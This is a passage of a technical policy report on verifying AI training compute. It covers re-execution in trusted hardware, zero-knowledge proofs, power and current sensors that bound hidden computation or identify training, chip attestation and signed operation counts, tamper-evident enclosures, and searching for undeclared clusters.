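*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on larger models. Its system, AFTUNE, lets customers check whether a cloud company has fine-tuned a model as agreed. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and records hashes of the values that pass between blocks. To check a block, the customer has the cloud company repeat it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. Training is divided into blocks because such an environment usually can't hold a whole large model.

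| Model | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 training samples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |

Larger blocks reduce the extra training time and storage, but they take longer to check, and rounding errors build up over the longer calculation. Most of the extra time comes from calculating hashes, and its share tends to shrink as models grow.

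Storage would be a greater obstacle for a long run. With the largest blocks, training Qwen3-14B on 2,048 samples took 128 seconds and produced 179 GB of records. At that rate, the same small system would produce about seven petabytes in 60 days, unless the auditor checked blocks during training and let the developer delete them. But a developer that sees which blocks the auditor chooses may learn to predict the next ones.

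Jin and colleagues found that the rounding errors were small enough for checking training, because sabotaging a model's weights required changes orders of magnitude larger than the errors from repeating a block in a 16-bit format. For inference, however, the 16-bit errors were large enough to conceal deliberate tampering, and the researchers recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor who repeats samples of inference to verify rollouts could face the same problem, because a loose tolerance might let the developer substitute outputs produced with less compute.

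AFTUNE would need changes before it could audit training compute. A customer using AFTUNE supplies the data and knows the hash of the starting model, whereas an auditor would get both from the developer under investigation. The customer also usually worries mainly that the cloud company did too little work. AFTUNE had a calculated 99.3% chance of catching a company that skipped half the training steps when 5% of blocks were checked.

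### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace sampling. The developer would use this cryptographic method to prove that the declared training, applied to data with a given hash, produced the final weights. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the data or weights, and without repeating any training.

This is currently too expensive for large models. According to Jin and colleagues, leading systems for proving inference take thousands of times as long as the inference, adding up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving training is harder still, though one system, VeriLoRA, does it for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. If proving a full training run cost even 1,000 times as much as the run, a proof for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12.5 billion at Heim's prices.

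Proofs that took less compute to produce would remove the uncertainty of sampling. But like checkpoints, they would not reveal the compute used to generate the training data, so a developer could prove that every declared update was correct and still leave that compute out.

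## What can power meters and other external sensors establish?

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, including any that the developer leaves out of its records. A verifier could measure that energy with its own meter on a power cable, without trusting the developer's chips or software. Baker and colleagues propose using such meters to check whether a site's declared jobs account for all the computing it seems to have done. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists power, heat and network measurements among the ways to monitor declared sites.

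Power meters and other external sensors give only a loose limit on how much computation took place, because the energy used per operation varies widely. They are better at showing what kind of computation it was.

### Estimating operations from energy

A 2026 experiment tested how well energy predicts operation counts when the verifier can first calibrate its estimate on similar work. It used two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip, to run short imitations of language-model training in 91 configurations that varied in features such as model width, number of layers and sequence length. The test included only the 88 configurations that kept the chips at least 80% busy, and each ran ten times. A software library calculated the true operation counts from matrix sizes.

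The simplest version of the estimator used only power readings:

operations = (energy above idle − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher fitted the overhead power and the energy per operation to a random two-thirds of the configurations, then applied the formula to the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The median error was 12.9%. Adding terms for memory traffic and for data passing between the chips raised it to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the run lowered it to 10.4%.

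If the errors are roughly normal, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 15%, and 12.9% to about 19%. The neural network would then barely meet the European Commission's 30% margin, if the Commission meant it to cover 95% of cases. Deliberately altered workloads raised the median error to about 25%.

The conditions also made estimation easier, because all the workloads used 16-bit arithmetic and the power readings came from the chips' own sensors. A verifier who doesn't know the number format must allow for a much wider range of energy use per operation.

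### Why one energy total fits many operation counts

Kimpson and colleagues studied how much computation a developer could hide from a verifier with a perfect power meter. They model a chip's power as

P = rF + P0

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P0 is the overhead, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing. Suppose the meter reads 280 watts and the overhead is 80 watts. If each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip is performing 2 × 10^14 operations per second. If each uses two picojoules, it is performing half as many. The meter shows 280 watts in both cases.

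Kimpson and colleagues measured how much r varies by running matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy per operation, including a share of the overhead, ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit integers to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A chip that drew 300 watts for an hour could therefore have performed between 5.5 × 10^16 and 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

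| Source of variation | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | Factor of 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | Factor of 1.9 |
| Voltage, which changes with clock speed | Factor of about 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |
| Where the chip stores the numbers | Factor of 1.04 |

Longer formats use more energy because they need larger circuits. The values being multiplied also affect energy use, because transistors use energy mainly when they switch on or off, and multiplying zeros switches very few of them. Storage location would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time moving data. Even when the format was always 16-bit, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

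### How much computation could a meter miss?

Kimpson and colleagues express what a power meter can establish as a bound on hidden work. The bound is the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the meter reading, divided by the number the machine could have performed at its peak speed in the declared format. A bound of 1 means that the hidden work could be as large as everything the machine could have done in that format.

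The bound assumes that the declared work really took place and used the declared number format, which the verifier would have to confirm separately, for example by re-executing part of it. Two limits then apply to any hidden work. It has to fit within the uncertainty about energy:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

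It also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the declared work for one second is 42% of that, or 1.31 × 10^14 operations, then at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules each it could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules, a range of 143 joules. The overhead is uncertain by another 41 joules, which brings the total uncertainty to 184 joules. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments, on 8-bit integers, added 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 joules could power 3.6 × 10^14 of them, or 1.16 times the number of 16-bit operations the chip can perform in that second.

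The same number would also just fit into the remaining 58% of the second, because an A100 performs 8-bit integer operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This makes 42% the worst case, because less declared work would reduce the uncertainty about energy and more would reduce the free time.

The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst value of every quantity at once, and perhaps no real program could combine them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also looked for hidden work that a real chip could do undetected. They compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work, one of which also contained undeclared operations. The energy totals were close enough to pass the verifier's test even when the undeclared operations came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

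If the verifier could assume that any hidden work used 16-bit arithmetic, the bound would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for someone training a frontier model, because 8-bit integers are poorly suited to pre-training. It is weaker for newer chips, which also support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used for most of V3's training.

### What would tighten the bound

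The verifier can reduce the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The table adds one condition at a time. The third column applies each bound to a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 A100s, which could perform 3.2 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 60 days. This calculation assumes that the result for one chip holds for all of them.

| Condition added | Bound | Hidden operations not excluded |
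|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The verifier re-executes the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real transformer layer | 0.071 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| The chip was running throughout, not starting cold | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

A verifier that re-executes the declared work on its own chips learns how much energy the work should have used, so it no longer has to allow for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. It still has to allow for slight differences between the two sets of chips. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3%, and Kimpson and colleagues allow a difference of 0.05 picojoules. Allowing 0.2 picojoules, which might be more realistic for chips from another manufacturer, would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

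Nobody can yet meet this condition in full, because the verifier also has to know the clock speed of the developer's chips. Faster clocks need higher voltages, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than checking the format alone. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed reading, or the site could lock its clocks at an agreed speed. An antenna beside the rack might also work, since a circuit gives off radio waves at the frequency at which it switches. None of these methods is ready for use, and the last two rows of the table depend on one of them.

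**A minimum energy for hidden work.** The 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful computation. Kimpson and colleagues also measured a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted to 8-bit integers and run on real text. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same uncertain energy could power only a fifth as many hidden operations. However, the verifier can't check what undeclared work consists of, and the measurement covers only two versions of one layer. Other useful computations might need less energy.

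An A100 that has not yet started a program draws less overhead power than one with data already in memory. Ruling out the first case narrows the uncertainty in the overhead from 41 to 31 watts. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, the bound would fall further, to about 0.030.

In the invented cluster, the first two bounds leave room for a hidden run above the EU threshold of 10^25, and the last two do not. Power metering could therefore rule out such a run only if the verifier knew the clock speed and was right about the minimum energy of hidden work. Restricting the number formats chips can use might also help. The draft treaty lists this measure as a way to separate AI from other computing, but it would also reduce the largest source of variation in energy per operation.

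### From one chip to a data centre

All these figures come from A100s in one computing cluster, and other chips will use different amounts of energy for the same computation. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed, so the measured ranges may be too narrow. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, not an outside meter.

An outside meter would also record power that never reaches the chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find undeclared sites, estimates that a server uses about 1,000 watts for each H100 and that cooling adds 30 to 110%. If the verifier knew nothing else about the cooling, that range alone would create 800 watts of uncertainty per chip, more than the chip's 700-watt rating from Nvidia. Metering the racks separately from the cooling would remove most of that uncertainty, but the rack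 readings would still include losses in the servers' power supplies.

Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility. A developer can divide declared work among thousands of chips in many ways, and how much it could hide depends on the division. However, their method uses only total energy and ignores changes in power over time, which can help identify the type of work even though they reveal little about the number of operations.

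### Telling training from inference

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process a batch of text, exchange their results, and update the model's parameters. Power draw is high during the calculation and lower during the exchange. Inference on a stream of users' requests has no such regular cycle.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and used them to train a classifier of 400 decision trees that vote on each case. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy when nobody was trying to mislead it. It was also more than 99% accurate on each GPU model that had been left out of its training data.

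It wrongly identified about 3% of other work as training. At a site with 10,000 chips that only ran inference, around 300 would be wrongly flagged at any given time, so a regulator would need to combine many readings before accusing anyone. The readings come from the monitored chips themselves, so the result holds only if the hardware can prevent tampering.

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) avoided that dependence by using an external sensor, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that detects the magnetic field produced by changes in the current, and they sampled it ten million times a second.

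They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other programs or an idle chip. The AI recordings covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier was 97% accurate on language models that were not in its training data. Its macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955 out of 1. This score gives the three categories equal weight, so a classifier cannot do well just by labelling most recordings as training, the most common category.

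The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which shows up as a short drop in power because it depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data in memory. Most of the useful information was below 20 kHz. Accuracy changed little when the researchers kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be good enough.

All of these classifiers can become less accurate when an operator tries to avoid detection, especially with methods missing from the classifiers' training data. Retraining the classifiers on such cases restored much of the lost accuracy, and avoiding detection usually made the operator's AI training slower or less efficient.

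### Comparing the current with the declared work

A classifier like this has to learn what every form of training looks like. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that can be built without any examples of training. The verifier records the chip's supply current while the chip runs the workload the developer declared, and later flags anything that looks different.

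Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, again with a clamped probe. The declared activities were idling and running a small language model to process prompts and generate text. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 periods of training between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

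The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The detector raised no alarms during that half-hour, but such a short test is statistically consistent with a rate of up to six false alarms an hour. The language model had only 168 million parameters, and a company that serves many large models would have far more declared work to record.

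An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. When the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. After an alarm, the verifier would have to investigate, and might find an honest mistake.

The method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them altogether, the error was obvious because the detector was in alarm for nearly all of the idle time. Other errors are harder to notice. The detector uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the level at which it raises an alarm. When the idle chip was only in the second set, it scored as so unfamiliar that the alarm level rose above the scores for training. The detector then missed all 188 periods of training, but it seemed to be working perfectly because it raised no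 alarms on the declared work.

A verifier can catch this error by running known training on the chip. The working detector flagged 100% of the windows from that training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. The reference recordings also need to span several days, because a detector based on a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of the same declared inference on other days. The verifier has to supervise the recordings, since the detector could end up accepting the kind of training that got into them.

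### One meter for a whole facility

Putting probes on individual chips would be a large undertaking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that sensors for chip activity could be ready in one to three years. Mass-producing them could take many months or a couple of years, because there are perhaps a few million high-performance AI chips in the world. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* also notes that external meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to extend to large clusters.

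A single meter on a facility's supply would be much simpler. The size of the load would not be enough to identify AI training, because Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as do other kinds of facility. But thousands of chips training one model pause together roughly once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw should fall and rise with each pause.

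*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. The rhythm of training drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Given five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

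The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to follow a cycle that also lasts about a second. Most smart meters on American commercial buildings record only every 15 minutes or every hour, according to Parshall, which is too slow for this.

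A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period means about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduced the number of false alarms by combining evidence from successive periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

Real sites could be less predictable than the simulation. Its model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and had no facility data to check it against. Other work with a regular cycle, such as running a large batch of evaluations, could also trigger the detector. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a site's power demand could remove the signal before it reached the meter, even if installed only to protect the grid. The verifier would then need to place its meter between that equipment and the chips.

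### From the kind of work to the amount

Identifying training would be enough to enforce a rule that a site may run only inference. Enforcing a compute threshold also requires estimating the number of training operations, and knowing how long the chips spent training can help to set an upper limit on that number. Suppose sensors showed that the 20,000 A100s in the invented cluster spent at most 10% of the 60 days on training. They could have performed no more than 3.2 × 10^24 training operations, even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This limit depends on time and peak speed, so the verifier does not need to know the energy per operation. Allowing for 8-bit integer arithmetic would double the limit to 6.5 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold.

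The limit would leave out the compute used to generate rollouts and private synthetic data, because a sensor would classify it as inference. The European Commission counts both. In the invented example used earlier to compare counting rules, they made up nearly a quarter of the Commission's total.

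## What could attestation by the hardware prove?

A probe on a power cable cannot show which number format a chip is using or how fast its clock is running. That information exists inside the chip, along with counts of its activity. If the chip could sign this information in a way its owner could not forge, a verifier would no longer have to infer it from outside. Chips already sign statements about themselves through a procedure called remote attestation. These statements identify the chip and the software it started with, but they do not include the number of operations it has performed.

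### How remote attestation works

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
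4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

The hash in step 3, which engineers call a "measurement", identifies the code that was loaded, not how much computation it performed. Suppose a developer starts the same training program twice, once for 1,000 steps and once for 100,000. If the program reads the number of steps from a settings file after it has loaded, the two hashes are identical.

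Nvidia built attestation into the H100 for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted so that the cloud company cannot read it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) says the H100 has to work with a server processor that offers similar protection, so the verifier needs a report from each. Protection initially covered only one H100 at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between the GPUs in a multi-GPU system built on the newer Blackwell chips. A run on 10,000 chips would still involve 1,250 eight-GPU servers, and someone would have to show that their separate reports came from the same run.

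Some companies are extending attestation to cover what happens after start-up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system from EQTY Lab in which a temporary key signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs could then confirm which program ran on which data. However, the developer could run other software at other times without logging it, so signed logs would give only a lower bound on the chip's work, as re-execution does. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot permanent, so that the chip runs only software that records every job and the owner cannot delete the records.

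### What a signed operation count would need

The chip would first need a counter that its owner cannot alter, because a signature would not help if the owner could change the number before the chip signed it. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that someone with administrator access can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and that the H100 has no sealed log.

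A count with a genuine signature could still be wrong by a factor of two, because existing activity counters do not record the number format. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip's operation count is available, and suggest obtaining it from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use. Each of these methods would introduce its own errors.

The count also has to be linked to a particular model. A chip may be used to answer users' questions in the morning and to train a model in the afternoon, and its counter would add the two together. In a large run, thousands of chips continually exchange results, so adding up their totals can count the same work several times.

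### Adding up the work of many chips

Petrie and Aarne illustrate double counting with two chips. The first performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to the second, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

The proposed solution attaches a log to every message, with a separate entry for each chip that contributed. The returning message would list 2,000 operations for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. The first chip already has an entry for itself, so it adds only the second chip's entry. When two logs give different counts for a chip, the higher count replaces the lower one, because a chip's count can only rise. Each chip restarts before the run to erase its memory, then begins with a new identifier and a count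 of zero. An entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would take about 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

The log includes everything each contributing chip has done since it restarted, whether or not that work improved the model, so it gives an upper bound. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible exception for work that never leads to a message. A chip that generated only training examples that the developer rejected, and sent nothing afterwards, would never appear in the log. The European Commission counts discarded examples toward the legal total when the data is not public, so the log could fall short of that total.

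Data from outside the cluster could hide much larger amounts of compute, for example if a developer split one run into several and loaded the saved weights as ordinary data. If the saved file carried a signed copy of its log, the count would continue from where it had stopped. For files without a log, Petrie and Aarne propose two rules:

- **Explanation.** The chip records a hash of the incoming data, and an auditor later confirms, perhaps by sampling, that people produced the data.
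- **Delay.** The chip accepts the data only if someone can show that it existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs and would spend more than two years waiting between them.

Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, provided the log recorded their size.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could combine detailed "receipts" into a signed statement that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations. A developer could then prove that training used less than 10^25 FLOP without publishing the log or revealing the actual total.

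To show that it had trained no other large model, the company would need receipts for all its chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest checking that the receipts add up to the data centre's total capacity. Comparing chip-hours would work better, because chips run well below their peak speed. If signed records covered 95% of the time on 10,000 H100s over 60 days, the chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10^24 8-bit operations in the other 5%, about half the EU threshold. Over four months, the same 5% gap could hide a run just above the threshold.

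### Three designs for a protected meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that the owner cannot easily alter.

James Petrie has proposed a design that works like a prepaid electricity meter. The manufacturer spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs. A block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, and it disables its circuitry when the allowance runs out. To continue, the chip needs a new licence with a valid digital signature. The regulator would know how much computation it had licensed, and so the most the chip could have done, even if the chip never reported anything.

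Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to free the whole chip. But the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attacks that disturb the circuit or read secrets from its power use.

The second design puts the meter in a separate guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. The processor keeps the log, encrypts outgoing data and signs claims about the work done. It could also repeat a small sample of the accelerator's calculations to check that they match what the developer declared. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its signing key.

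A guarantee processor can be simpler than an accelerator, and its maker could publish the design without revealing an accelerator company's secrets. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can already replace these cards, and some cards can read the accelerator's memory directly. Ansari worries mainly that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure and that passing all traffic through it could slow the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all data on the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of the chips' computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this load.

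The cheapest design would adapt the performance counters already in accelerators and add a maximum set by a licence. Ansari also considers it the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults and software can access them through the firmware. He would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

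### How soon could they be ready?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Remote attestation built on commercial hardware | Near-term |
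| Remote attestation that resists a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Claims signed by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' cryptographic signatures | Speculative |

Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype of a guarantee processor, but it relies on detailed power measurements, so it doesn't show that the full design works.

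*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that hardware could support private, verifiable reports of how much compute was used, but it treats feasibility and possible attacks as open research questions. The report came out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. James Petrie co-wrote it, so it is not an independent endorsement of his designs.

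Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, verifiers could start relying on them between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the accelerator, including one to four years to change the designs and about three or four for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier training.

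The delay matters partly because a government can currently influence most of the world's supply of advanced chips by regulating a handful of firms. Ansari warns that this may no longer be true by the time the mechanisms are ready.

Adding devices to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years, and outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million.

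### Testing a chip without trusting its firmware

Some chips have no signing key, and an owner may have modified the firmware on others. Monfared and colleagues tested whether a verifier could find out how busy such a chip is by sending it calculations and timing the answers. If the chip is also doing other work, the answers should take longer.

Three of the four tests keep the chip calculating continuously. One searches for inputs with unusual hashes, and another performs a long chain of multiplications in which each step needs the previous result. The third multiplies matrices 32,768 numbers wide, so it uses the same matrix units as AI training. The verifier can check the product without repeating the multiplication. It multiplies the chip's answer by a random list of numbers, multiplies the original matrices by the same list, and compares the results. Five rounds of this check take about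 1/2,000 of the work of the full multiplication, and a wrong answer has at most a one-in-32 chance of passing all five.

The researchers ran these tests on an H100 and on a T4, a smaller and older Nvidia chip. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But running the tests continuously used more power and slowed the language model, so a company would be reluctant to do it.

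The fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, it asks for a hash that depends on that data and on a new random number. If the owner has moved the data into the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. The test detected a 72-billion-parameter model, which did not fit beside the data, and barely slowed models that did fit.

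When an owner declares a chip idle, a memory test could help confirm that the chip is not running a large model. The test is less effective against training on a cluster, because developers divide a model among many chips. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and related values, not counting activations, so a model with 405 billion parameters would fit on about 325 chips if the test left 20 of each chip's 80 gigabytes free.

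Monfared and colleagues do not give false-alarm or missed-detection rates, and they say their tests cannot prove a chip ran a program correctly. The tests also cannot tell apart two chips of the same model, so an owner could run them on a spare chip in place of a busy one. But timing can identify the type of chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, built a program that an ordinary cloud customer can run without the manufacturer's key. It identified Nvidia's B200, for example, by the extra 15.5 nanoseconds a signal takes to cross between the chip's two halves.

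### Location checks and US law

The software-based location checks that Ansari rates as near-term also depend on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

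US policy on chip security has concentrated on location and theft. Petrie and colleagues describe the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that set security conditions for some data centres abroad. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal that May. The same month, members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed requiring location verification for export-controlled chips. The bill was aimed at smuggling and did not propose metering training compute. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

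### Can the hardware withstand its owner?

Confidential computing mainly protects against attackers who control a server's software. A developer that wants to hide a training run also owns the chips and can work on them in private for months. Researchers showed in 2025 that physical attacks can defeat current confidential-computing hardware at low cost. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's system is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

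Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in confidential-computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. But some products have improved. Publicly known methods of bypassing secure boot on iPhones now work only if the owner has not updated the operating system for several years.

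Even with secure hardware, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, whose certificates authenticate every report. If China were checking American data centres, it would have to rely on an American company. Much of Nvidia's system is also closed to outsiders. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct parts of it by observing its drivers, and could only speculate about others. The paper found that the system encrypts most commands and data but leaves some information about them exposed in shared memory.

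Petrie and Aarne would address this by publishing the guarantee processor's design, so that each side could check randomly chosen chips against it. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two agree on.

Chip owners have reasons for distrust too, because a meter could leak secrets and a licensing system could let a foreign government switch off their chips. A meter that only signs claims would not create an off-switch. If a treaty required licences, it could also require several governments to approve any change to the rules. Petrie and colleagues originally hoped that chips could enforce agreed rules automatically without reporting anything to anyone. They now consider this infeasible, partly because states might see it as violating their sovereignty.

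None of the built-in designs would cover chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external checks might cover older chips without built-in security, but leave open whether the checks would work in every case.

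### Evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that a breakable meter can still deter companies and criminals if breaking it costs more than complying. A state could defeat almost any single chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces of the work. He compares this with nuclear safeguards, where inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering they cannot prevent.

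Compute thresholds suit this approach because a large run needs many chips. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and wants to hide 10^25 operations within 60 days. Even if the chips ran at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the developer would have to tamper with about 975 of them. An inspector who examined 30 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would need only about 160 altered chips, and the inspector would have to examine about 185 for the same chance. These figures assume that tampering always leaves visible evidence. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly broken some Cold War seals, so they recommend combining several kinds of protection.

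One suggestion is to embed a conductive mesh in the wall of the enclosure and derive the signing key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the wall would change those properties, so the device could no longer produce valid signatures. An inspector could then detect the damage remotely by asking for a signature.

Evidence of tampering is enough to verify past work, but it would not stop an owner who no longer cared about being caught. The enclosure could guarantee that chips will stay within a limit in future only if it disabled them before an attacker could bypass the meter. Companies already sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection, but nobody has shown that these devices' defences would work on accelerators, which are larger and give off far more heat.

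Random inspection would also miss a weakness built into every chip at the factory. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Comparing chips with each other would not reveal the weakness, so an inspector would need to compare a chip with a design that both sides had examined.

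## How could undisclosed training runs be found?

A company could train one model on a fully metered cluster and declare the run accurately, then secretly train a larger model. Measuring the declared run, however precisely, would not reveal the second one. Arms-control specialists use the term "completeness" for the separate question of whether a declaration leaves anything out.

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undisclosed training runs into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that nobody used the known clusters for large undeclared jobs, and that there are no large clusters it doesn't know about. Success at one task does not make up for failure at the other. If a verifier would catch 95% of violations at known clusters but only 30% at hidden ones, a cheating developer would use a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught. A developer could also combine smaller violations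 of both kinds, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each task at, for example, half the overall limit.

### Balancing capacity against declared use

For known clusters, the main method is compute accounting:

unexplained compute = compute the chips performed − verified compute of declared jobs

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, no such run took place on those chips. In principle, a verifier could track electricity or data in the same way. Baker and colleagues prefer chips because high-end accelerators have few uses outside AI and take up a lot of space, whereas electricity has many other uses and datasets are easy to hide.

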